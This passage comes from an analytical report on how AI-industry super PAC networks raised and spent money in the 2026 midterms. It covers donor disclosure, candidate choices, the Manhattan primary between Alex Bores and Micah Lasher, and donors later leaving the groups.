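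Michael Cohen replied that the practice was standard, which is true in Washington. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, told the Los Angeles Times that anonymous political money "has become very normalized now." Another AI group may soon do the same. Transformer expected Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Trump's longtime adviser Taylor Budowich, to set up its own super PAC.

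But Transformer had already acknowledged that nonprofits often fund super PACs. Its complaint was about consistency, which Cohen's reply does not address. The group did not address it either, and declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Its spokesman said the group was carrying the public's call for safeguards into an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy." Leading the Future has named its donors, which helps voters judge that charge against it.

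The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure laws for everyone. That would suit a group that fears losing donors if it alone discloses them, because its opponents would have to do the same. The Center also wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, which would prevent both networks from operating in their present form. Congress is unlikely to do either soon, so Public First Action can still choose whether to disclose its donors.

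### Leading the Future's filings

Named donors account for practically all of the money in the rival network, compared with about 15 percent in the Public First network. Citation Needed counted $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission by July. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to filings cited by Stan, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Ron Conway gave $500,000, a company linked to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 and Perplex AI gave $100,000, which brings the total from named donors to $75.85 million.

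Press figures for this network also need checking. In June the Los Angeles Times reported that the network had $100 million tied to one venture capital firm, separate from the Brockmans' $25 million. That is more than the network's super PACs had reported raising from all donors. The figure may include pledges.

The filing names Perplex AI as the donor of $100,000, but it does not show whether the company is really separate from Perplexity, the federal contractor. That depends on facts a donor list does not contain, such as whose money it was. Transformer could raise the question because the donor's name was public. If the gift had gone through a nonprofit, outsiders would not have known to ask.

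Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, discloses as little about its donors as Public First Action does. It receives money from Leading the Future and, according to Transformer, almost certainly has other donors it does not name. But as of April it was not sending money to super PACs, so it was not hiding who paid for the network's election ads.

Leading the Future's total spending also exceeds its independent expenditures, though the gap is smaller. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Subtracting Public First's part leaves roughly $27 million for Leading the Future, and Stan cites a WIRED report that it spent about $10 million more on the general election. Its independent expenditures therefore come to about $37 million, out of at least $54 million in total spending. The $3 million for its state committee in Florida, its gifts to Build American AI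 and its payments to staff and consultants would explain some of the difference. As a super PAC, Leading the Future had to list these payments, but the complaint about Think Big and American Mission alleges that some of the listed recipients are shell companies.

The cash balances also roughly agree. The network raised about $76 million and spent at least $54 million, so it should have had no more than $22 million left. According to Stan, it ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

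Disclosure on this side worsened in the last weeks before the election. Building the Future, the new super PAC that began advertising in mid-October, is closely linked to Leading the Future, according to Miller and colleagues. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The last regular reports due before the election covered donations only through October 14, so the committee did not have to name later donors until December. This left South Carolina voters in much the same position as Colorado voters in June.

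## Choosing which races to enter

Both networks spent most of their money in party primaries, months before November. Their super PACs have to report every candidate they spend money to support or oppose, so outsiders can learn far more about the networks' choice of races than about their donors.

### Why they preferred primaries

In most congressional districts one party is nearly certain to win in November, so its primary decides who gets the seat. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they can't choose by party label, so an ad that makes a name familiar can matter more. Leading the Future thought money spent in primaries worked better both for making candidates known and for shaping their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

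Primary campaigns also tend to have small budgets. The Texas Tribune reported that Leading the Future's Republican committee paid for nearly half of the advertising for Chris Gober, who won the nomination for an open House seat in Texas. In a close general election, the same amount would have added little to what the national parties spend.

Texas had several open seats in 2026 because of retirements and new district lines. The state holds a runoff when nobody wins a majority, so a committee can wait to see who is likely to win. Leading the Future stayed out of the first round in a Lubbock district, then spent $579,000 on Tom Sell within weeks after he won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any rival's share. Public First entered its Texas races earlier but also spent more after the first round. It put almost $480,000 into Carlos De La Cruz's race before the March primary and about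 $1 million afterward.

An AI group gains more from spending on a race when its money is more likely to change the winner and when the candidates differ more on AI. Suppose that $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points. If she would write AI bills and her opponent would block them, the spending adds a one-in-twenty chance of electing a member who writes those bills instead of one who blocks them. If both would vote for the same bills, the group gains almost nothing except her goodwill, however close the race is. Goodwill has some value, and so does the effect on other politicians who notice the spending, but both are much harder to measure.

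### The candidates

By December 1, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent money for or against six candidates, and Defending Our Values PAC for or against ten, according to Transformer. NDTV Profit reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates the network backed won seats, but it did not list them all. The table gives the November result for candidates named in post-election reports. For most of the others, it gives the primary result, based on CNBC's July finding that everyone the network had supported except Alex Bores had won so far. A dash means that the main press reports on AI money in the midterms did not cover the point.

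| Candidate and race | Party | Amount | Record or position on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs and Democracy PAC** | | | | |
| Alex Bores, New York 12th | D | $15.03 million for | Wrote New York's AI law | Lost primary |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina 4th | D | $1.62 million for | Co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission | Won primary and seat |
| Gabe Evans, Colorado 8th | R | $599,445 against | — | Lost seat |
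| Brian Poindexter, Ohio 7th | D | $570,204 for | — | Won primary |
| Colin Allred, Texas | D | $399,676 for | Wants federal rules that leave state laws in force, and chip export controls | Won runoff |
| Bob Brooks, Pennsylvania | D | $263,250 for | Campaigned on unease about data centers | Won seat |
| **Defending Our Values PAC** | | | | |
| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas 35th | R | $1.49 million for | Supports AI development, chip export controls and better security at AI labs | Won runoff |
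| Celeste Maloy, Utah 3rd | R | $998,739 for | Opposed preemption; introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks | Won primary |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama 2nd | R | $959,908 for | — | — |
| Alexandra Mealer, Texas 9th | R | $904,612 for | Wants uniform national rules based on President Trump's framework | Won runoff |
| Scott Singer, Florida 25th | R | $857,426 for | — | Won nomination, lost in November |
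| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma Senate | R | $808,341 for | — | Won primary |
| John Cowan | R | $758,576 for | — | — |
| Daniel Franzese, Florida 25th | R | $740,265 against | — | Lost nomination to Singer |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | R | $262,625 for | Sponsored a bill to limit exports of AI chips | Won primary |
| Briscoe Cain, Texas 9th | R | $98,042 against | — | Lost to Mealer |

The Democratic committee spent more overall, $18.49 million against $7.88 million, but only because of Bores's race. Excluding that race, it spent about $3.46 million, less than half the Republican committee's total. One likely reason is that Democrats in Congress were already fairly willing to regulate AI, while Republican support was scarcer because it meant disagreeing with a president of their own party.

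### Advocates, likely winners and enemies

The committees' filings leave out money that the network sent through other groups. The network transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News, in addition to the $2 million that reached Manny Rutinel's primary through Latino Victory Fund. These transfers, the $15 million for Bores, and the ads against Evans, Rutinel's Republican opponent, add up to more than $20 million for the races of three Democrats who had written state AI laws. That is about two-thirds of the network's traceable spending on congressional races.

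A proven advocate can draft a bill, explain it to colleagues and resist pressure to weaken it. Electing one also sends a message to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's supporters wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion." But a well-known advocate attracts opposition, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores.

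Kevin Hern of Oklahoma had no comparable record on AI, but he was the frontrunner in his Senate primary and had Trump's endorsement. The rival network, Leading the Future, was also backing him, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Public First's $808,341 probably made little difference to whether he won. It seems more like an attempt to build a good relationship with a future senator, and Leading the Future presumably had the same aim.

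Both networks also helped Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for him, and he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First ran ads citing his apparent opposition to preemption, Arizona Capitol Times reported. The Democrats Leading the Future endorsed included Josh Gottheimer, whom Public First Action had praised in an ad. Another was Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026).

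Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that AI committees were mostly trying to "elect kindred spirits" rather than change anyone's mind. He added that new members may have little influence over policy, which depends on the majority party and committee seats. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thought the spending could also affect politicians it did not help, because they might fear angering the industry.

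Public First has given legislators little reason to fear voting against AI rules. Only about 5 percent of its two committees' spending, $1.4 million, went to ads against candidates, and all three targets were Republicans. Two of them, Franzese and Cain, were running against candidates the network supported. The third, Evans, was the only sitting member of Congress it opposed. By contrast, Leading the Future put nearly 30 percent of its primary spending into trying to defeat Bores. Public First's restraint fits its need for allies in both parties.

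### North Carolina's 4th district

Valerie Foushee, the incumbent in a heavily Democratic district around Durham, faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner who had also run against her in 2022. Senator Bernie Sanders and the progressive group Justice Democrats supported Allam. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million on Foushee, much of it in the last week or so of the campaign. Her own campaign had reported raising just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

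Foushee won in March by about 1,200 votes, with 49.18 percent to Allam's 48.22 in the unofficial result reported by Carolina Journal. Allam would have won if about 600 of Foushee's voters had switched to her, so the committee's money could easily have decided the race, though it is not certain that it did. Another committee, Article One, spent $600,000 for Foushee, and American Priorities, a super PAC that opposes the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent nearly $1 million for Allam. The AI ads also gave Allam something to campaign against, and Foushee had beaten her by much more in 2022.

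Allam made the money a main subject of her campaign. In late February she said that AI companies were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had entered the race. Just before the vote, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude. Her last ad linked Anthropic to both the strikes and Foushee's supporters. Nobody outside the network yet knew that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections. When Allam conceded, she wrote that "the AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress."

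The loss also angered other people on the left, some of whom blamed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and New York mayor Zohran Mamdani for not endorsing Allam. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) called Foushee the candidate of "the AI lobby." Public First had formed to fight an AI lobby, but its critics saw both sides as groups of rich AI donors and gave little weight to which one wanted transparency rules.

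Foushee appealed to a group that wanted federal legislation. As co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, she would help shape her party's position, and her seat was safe in November. She listed regulating AI among her priorities after the primary. But critics have accused the commission of being too close to industry, and Allam wanted a nationwide moratorium on new data centers. Foushee opposed a data center planned in the district but thought local leaders should decide. Someone who wanted to slow AI development could reasonably have preferred Allam, since a moratorium would probably slow it more than a rule requiring companies to publish safety plans. Public First wanted safeguards that a majority in Congress might accept, which made Foushee the easier choice.

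Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's. That may have been true in March, but by the fall the public had turned further against the industry.

### Utah's 3rd district

In Utah, the candidates disagreed about AI much more clearly. Celeste Maloy had been a go-between for Utah legislators and the White House after the administration stopped Doug Fiefia's bill. At a debate on June 16 she said she had "worked hard" against proposals to block most state AI rules, which she associated with Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. "The feds aren't as nimble as the states are," she said, according to Deseret News. Maloy has also introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, so Public First could cite her legislative work as well as her promises.

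Her opponent, Phil Lyman, argued that cumbersome rules would destroy the free market in AI. He thought warnings about losing to China were an excuse to build Chinese-style surveillance in the United States. Voters who wanted Congress to regulate AI could therefore tell which candidate to choose, and those who distrusted both the government and Anthropic had a reason to prefer Lyman.

It is less clear that Maloy needed nearly $1 million. She had raised ten times as much as Lyman over the previous two months and had $256,000 left to his $7,700. But Lyman had come close to beating her among party delegates in April. In the last days of the race, the group Keeping America Strong spent $300,000 attacking her and carried a fake video of her, made with AI, on its website. Public First had spent most of its money by then, so it was not responding to that attack. Maloy won easily, according to Ellis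 Insight (2026).

Maloy's comfortable victory suggests that the money would have been more useful in a closer race. But she had opposed the White House on preemption, and the network had promised to help politicians who took that kind of risk. Other Republicans might have believed the promise less if the network had withheld support because she seemed likely to win. Chris Stewart, her former employer, also had a personal reason to want her re-elected, which makes the spending decision harder to judge.

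### Did the network support the wrong people?

One Thousand Means complained in its comment on Transformer that the network was alienating possible allies on the left, and the reaction to Foushee's victory supports that complaint. The newsletter's other complaint, about Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety, does not fit Maloy very well but fits Alexandra Mealer in Texas much better.

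Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that neither Mealer nor Colin Allred had much of a public record on AI. Mealer's website mentioned only "American Dominance in Critical Technology." A representative of Public First replied that both had expressed "strong views" on AI privately. Mealer later told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national regulations with safeguards and would work to turn Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws that burden AI companies too much, while Public First lists state authority over AI among its priorities. Her private views may have been closer to the network's, but voters could not check them, and a candidate hoping for $900,000 in ads has a strong incentive to sound enthusiastic in an interview.

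De La Cruz's website called for stronger chip export controls and better security at AI labs, two policies that AI safety groups want. He also had Trump's endorsement and had finished second in the first round, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Democrats' national campaign committee was supporting its party's candidate in the district. The network's largest Republican expenditure therefore went to a candidate who had to overtake the first-round leader in the runoff and then win a seat that Democrats were seriously contesting.

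The network had less to gain from the outcome of Allred's race. His views on AI, once he explained them, were close to what Public First wanted, but his opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, a fellow Democrat, had also called on Congress to regulate AI. The network spent nearly $400,000 helping Allred unseat her.

Even Public First's rival, Leading the Future, agrees that a federal law needs votes from both parties. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," which required some Republicans even after a very good year for Democrats. A group that waited for Republicans with long records on AI safety would have had few candidates to support, and Republicans like Maloy are valuable partly because there are so few of them.

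The network could have shown voters why it chose these Republicans by publishing their answers to a questionnaire before it bought ads. In February, Public First Action said it would send candidates a questionnaire on transparency, child protection and AI's effects on workers, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Voters could have compared the answers with what candidates said elsewhere, and the winners would have found it harder to go back on them in Congress.

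### The retreat before November

In July, Brad Carson told CNBC that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. By then, it had supported candidates in 11. It ultimately supported 17 congressional candidates, far below the plan, though Carson may have been counting state races as well. Miller and colleagues found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

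A week before the election, Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Since the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, that 5 percent was roughly $3 million. The share may have risen slightly afterward, because pro-industry committees were still spending on Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, which had become close only late in the campaign.

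Rick Claypool of Public Citizen blamed the industry's unpopularity, telling Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." A candidate in a close race has good reason to avoid help that an opponent can bring up in debates. In a safe seat, the same help does the candidate little harm. This is consistent with a WIRED report, relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, that Leading the Future saved most of its contributions for candidates who already expected to win.

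Public First's side must also have retreated partly because it was short of money. By the end of September its two party committees had a combined $1.3 million left, after spending more than ten times that on Bores. The nonprofit could have sent them more, but each additional dollar would have counted toward the tax limit on its campaign work. Leading the Future was not short of money, and finished the campaign with about $20 million unspent.

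Close general elections were also risky for groups that wanted allies in both parties. In a safe district's primary, a committee chooses between two members of the same party, but in a contested general election it helps decide which party controls the House, and the losing party's leaders may hold that against it. The ads against Evans were Public First's clearest exception to avoiding such races. The Downballot's *Why the first American pope just showed up in a campaign ad* describes Colorado's 8th as a swing district, and a Democrat who had written an AI law was running there.

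Public First also shifted some of its effort to advertising that Sledge's figure does not include. Over the summer, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, starting with more than $7 million in ads. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* named four of them: Donalds and Senators Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Josh Hawley, who had won re-election in 2024 and was not on the ballot. The first ads would cost nearly as much as Defending Our Values PAC spent on all its races through December 1.

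## The New York 12th district primary, step by step

Public First's Democratic committee spent about four-fifths of its advertising money on one open seat in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than 30 years in Congress. His district, New York's 12th, runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street and votes so heavily for Democrats that the winner of their June primary was almost certain to win the seat.

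### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores entered the race in October 2025. He had represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023 and has a master's degree in computer science. He worked for the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He says he left because the company renewed a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputes.

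AI donors cared about him because he was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill before signing it in December.

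The final law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing the dangers of their models. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in Doug Fiefia's Utah bill. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

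Bores wanted Congress to go further. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* describes a platform that included independent safety testing of the most advanced models and well-funded contingency plans, possibly with a kill switch, in case AI development became catastrophic. In April 2026 he added a plan to tax AI use and shares in the leading AI companies and pay the proceeds directly to people to compensate them for lost work.

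### The first target

In November 2025, about a month after Bores entered the race, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, so the announcement may also have put pressure on her, although no public evidence shows that the group intended this.

Transformer compares the decision to Fairshake's campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. If the author of a well-known AI law lost after many attack ads, other politicians might decide that writing one was not worth the trouble. By the time of the primary, Bores was still the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed.

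He was also a fairly safe target, because a committee that opposes a likely loser can probably claim a victory whether or not its ads work. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, gave him a 10 percent chance of winning. They gave Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, 61 percent.

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. He told voters that the industry was spending millions to stop him because he had regulated it. He also said that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI, which was unfair to his main opponent.

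### Lasher and the other candidates

Micah Lasher represented the Upper West Side. He had worked for Nadler and had been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. AI was less central to his campaign than to Bores's, but he promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, which went at least as far as the one-year moratorium in New York State that Bores had co-sponsored. Lasher also promised to resist the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and he wanted national wage insurance, which would replace part of the lost income of people who have to take worse-paid jobs.

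The other well-known candidates mostly campaigned on different subjects. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, said he could bring young people back to the Democratic Party. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to impeach President Trump and to serve only one term. Nina Schwalbe was a public health expert with much less money.

When The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not think of one. The two might well have voted the same way on most AI bills, which weakens the case for the money spent on his ads. The better argument for Bores was that he knew the subject in detail and would have focused on it in Congress, while Lasher would have had many other priorities. It is hard to say whether that difference was worth about $15 million, but it was smaller than the one between Celeste Maloy and Phil Lyman in Utah.

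### Who spent what, and when

These were the main outside spenders in the race.

| Spender | Aim | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Elect Bores | $13.2 million to $15.03 million, depending on the count | Began with $450,000 in February |
| You Can Push Back | Elect Bores | $3.3 million | By primary day |
| DREAM NYC | Elect Bores | $2.5 million | $581,549 by June 4 and $1.67 million by June 10 |
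| Guardrails Alliance | Elect Bores | $250,000 | After its launch on June 18 |
| Leading the Future network | Defeat Bores | Just over $8 million | From November 2025 |
| Michael Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | At least $10 million | By primary day |

In early June the *New York Times* counted $6.5 million in spending by four super PACs for Bores or against his opponents. By primary day the total exceeded $19 million, according to Transformer. If both counts are right, pro-Bores groups spent about two-thirds of the total in the last two and a half weeks. Employees of AI companies had also given more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

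Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because reporters counted different groups. Sledge counted only the two large networks' spending in FEC records, which came to $21.3 million. A Bloomberg News story syndicated by NDTV Profit puts the same two networks' spending at about $23 million, with $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The $27 million in Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* and in Transformer's article also includes spending by You Can Push Back, DREAM NYC and Guardrails Alliance. None of these totals includes Michael Bloomberg's money, since he was not an AI donor.

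The gap between $21.3 million and $23 million comes almost entirely from the trackers' different figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Transformer's figure for the committee rose from more than $13 million the day after the primary to $15.03 million by December, although the committee had no reason to buy ads for Bores after he lost.

Spending on the two sides was close when Bloomberg's money is included. Bloomberg, a former mayor of the city, and Leading the Future together spent at least $18 million, compared with $19 million to $21 million on Bores's side. Bloomberg spent more to elect Lasher than Leading the Future spent to stop Bores. The race looks more lopsided without his money, and news reports often noted that AI safety groups had spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future had spent against him.

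You Can Push Back may also have run a less visible campaign. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting Bores and evidence suggesting they were connected to the committee, according to a Verge report copied in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district*. The committee declined to comment to Politico.

### DREAM NYC

DREAM NYC was formally independent of both large networks, although its biggest donor worked for Anthropic. By the end of March it had raised $402,510, nearly all from three people, according to Transformer. Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic had given $290,000, Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street $100,000, and Elizabeth Wirsching $12,500. Ziegler later gave more, bringing his total to $790,000. Transformer describes the committee's wider group of backers as AI workers and people with links to effective altruism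 and AI safety.

DREAM NYC's spending nearly tripled in a week in early June. A notice it filed on June 11 reports $55,034 for mailers and a running total of about $1.67 million for Bores. On the same day it filed its pre-primary report, which covers April 1 to June 3. Donors who gave after June 3 would not appear in a report until July, so voters could see the late mailers in the committee's notices but not everyone who had paid for them.

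A watchdog's concern about DREAM NYC's closeness to Bores's campaign deserves some caution, because people in a small field often know each other, and a donor who admires a candidate and has friends on his staff breaks no law by funding a super PAC. FEC filings list payees, dates and amounts, but they don't show whether the committee planned its ads with the campaign. Readers can compare the committee's vendors with the campaign's and check whether anyone moved from one payroll to the other. Shared vendors or staff would justify more questions but would not prove coordination.

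### The result

The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on June 23, 2026. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that he had 39 percent of the vote to 35 for Bores. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reported a slightly different count, with 39.1 percent for Lasher, 34 for Bores, 10.8 for Schlossberg, 7.1 for Schwalbe and 6.1 for Conway. Lasher won the seat easily in November.

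Primary-night reports gave percentages but not vote totals, so the cost per vote for Bores can only be estimated. Nearly 88,000 people voted in the Democratic primary in the neighboring 10th district that day. If turnout in the 12th was about the same, Bores received roughly 31,000 votes. On that assumption, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $430 or $490 per vote, depending on which count of its spending is used. Adding the other three committees raises the figure to between $620 and $680. Bloomberg spent about $290 per vote for Lasher. If 120,000 people voted, all of these figures would be a little over a quarter lower.

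This average understates what each added vote cost, because many people would have voted for Bores without seeing any ads. If the ads won him a quarter of his votes, Jobs and Democracy PAC paid between $1,700 and $2,000 for each of those votes. On the same turnout estimate, Lasher led by about 3,500 votes, and 1,800 people switching from Lasher to Bores would have erased that lead.

### Why Bores lost

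The race was close enough that Leading the Future could plausibly say its ads decided it. Among other things, the ads attacked Bores for his work at Palantir, an effective subject in a district where few Democrats like Trump's immigration policy.

But Bores's position improved while the ads were running. Two polls in February had him at around 10 percent, although another already had him at 20. Four polls in May put him between 20 and 26 percent, with three showing him ahead of Lasher. On the day before the election, Kalshi traders gave him a 31 percent chance of winning, three times what they had given him in November. He might have risen further without the attacks. But the ads brought him a lot of free, mostly favorable press coverage, and he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

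The last weeks of the race are more useful for judging the ads because Bores's supporters spent the most then. An Emerson College poll in mid-May had Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20, with 32 percent undecided. By the final count, Lasher had gained 17 points and Bores 15, so the gap between them had barely changed during a period when Bores's supporters spent more than $12 million on advertising. The two sides' ads may have canceled each other out, or they may have had little effect on voters choosing between two similar Democrats. The poll surveyed 425 people and has a margin of error of about five points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

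Lasher's endorsements probably mattered more. Traders already made him the clear favorite in November, before any of the AI committees had run many ads. Nadler was popular and had represented the West Side for decades, and his support marked Lasher as the natural successor for voters there. But spreading that message took time and money. Lasher had only 6 percent in one February poll, so Bloomberg's $10 million may have mattered mostly because it publicized his endorsements.

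Bores also had important endorsements from the New York City Central Labor Council, the teachers' union and Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the East Side in Congress. Elsewhere in the city, the backing of party leaders was not enough. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed candidates in three competitive House primaries and all three won, two of them against sitting members. *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026) reported that Mamdani stayed out of the 12th district race. With no left-wing challenger near the top of the field, voters who wanted to reject the party establishment had no obvious candidate.

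Geography also helped Lasher. His base was on the west side of Central Park and Bores's was on the east. The West Side's Nadler had already beaten the East Side's Maloney in 2022, when redistricting merged their districts. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and carried many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Neighborhood loyalty can account for Lasher's strength at home, but not for Bores's worse than expected result on his own side of the park.

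One possibility is that Bores lost votes on the Upper East Side over Israel, but without a survey of those voters this is only a guess. The district has the largest Jewish constituency in the country, and Jewish Insider found that the race focused heavily on Israel even though the leading candidates mostly agreed. Lasher, who described himself as a proud Zionist, supported American funding for Israel's missile defenses. When candidates have similar policies, voters may choose the one whose commitment they trust more.

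Some voters may also have turned against Bores because of his backers. Lasher and Schlossberg both attacked his support from Anthropic's circle and from a cryptocurrency billionaire. As of February, most of his campaign donations had come from outside New York City, and only 12 percent from the district. In the 2022 Oregon race, people had similarly wondered why distant donors cared so much about Carrick Flynn. A commenter on Transformer's article said Bores would have been more credible "if he wasn’t taking millions from Anthropic." The company had barred its own gifts from being used in elections, but its employees' donations had helped pay for the ads.

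The difficulty with this explanation is that voters chose a candidate who had $10 million from another billionaire, Bloomberg. They may have minded his money less because he was a well-known former mayor with no AI company to protect. Bores also lost by only about four points, while Flynn lost by about 18 in the final count, so any backlash was much milder than the one in Oregon. Bores held local office, had sponsored a law, and could explain in one sentence why AI donors cared about his race.

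A last explanation is that the election was not really a vote on AI. Lasher had also promised to restrain the industry, so voters worried about data centers or surveillance could support him without compromising on those issues. After winning, he told the "two big AI companies" involved in the race that "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue in a Democratic primary, but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic either. The claim that opposition is survivable is well supported, since Bores finished a close second despite the largest attack that Leading the Future made on anyone. The evidence that AI is not a winning issue is weaker, because Lasher had taken similar positions on some of the AI questions that voters cared about most.

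Most likely, Lasher began with better endorsements and a stronger base, and Bores used the attention from the attacks to turn a long shot into a close race. The contest was decided by a few thousand votes, so either the attack ads or Bloomberg's money could still have changed the outcome.

### What happened to the donors afterward

Leading the Future responded to the result with a general statement rather than a celebration. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the group, cited the need for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." The group had defeated its first target, but it lost two of its best-known donors over the next four months.

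Public First Action, which was on the losing side, announced on June 30 that it had raised $20 million in ten days. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending to defeat candidates who favor regulation, according to Axios. The ten days began about three days before the primary, so some donors may have given while they still hoped Bores would win. Others may have promised the money earlier. Outsiders cannot confirm the figure, as Transformer noted of the group's overall total. If it is roughly right, donors were not discouraged by the expensive defeat they had just funded.

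#### Greg Brockman

OpenAI employees began protesting before the primary. In May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future, a super PAC that had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. On June 1, OpenAI said in a post, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the post reassured some employees. One of them, the alignment researcher Jason Wolfe, said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC.

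The same article gave employees reasons to keep asking. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, and people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Leading the Future replied that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to the nonprofit, and that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been loosely counting Brockman's personal gift as the company's, but if someone inside the network didn't distinguish between the two, employees had good reason to worry that members of Congress wouldn't either.

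The pressure grew after Bores lost. Leaked messages from OpenAI's Slack, first published by Semafor, showed that engineers and researchers were angry about Brockman's support for the group. They warned that it was damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. In September the *New York Times* reported that the Brockmans had backed out of giving a second $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying the PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI.

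That word suggests concern about the company more than a change of mind about AI policy. The threat to recruitment was probably the employees' strongest argument, since a leading AI company depends on a few researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. How much the New York race contributed is less clear. NDTV Profit places the pushback after the primary, but the meeting with Lehane took place a month before it. The attacks on Bores had been running since November, and they may have upset employees more than his defeat did.

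The missing $25 million equals about a third of what the network's super PACs had reported raising by July. The loss probably changed little in the midterms, since Leading the Future finished the campaign with money left over. It will matter more if the group wants to spend on the same scale in 2028.

#### Ron Conway

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given $500,000 to Leading the Future's Democratic committee, distanced himself from the network in mid-October, and his spokesperson said he would not donate again. NDTV Profit reported that Conway then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, but it did not say whether he left because of the Bores race. Democrats across the country were by then campaigning against big technology companies, which alone could have persuaded a longtime Democratic donor to leave.

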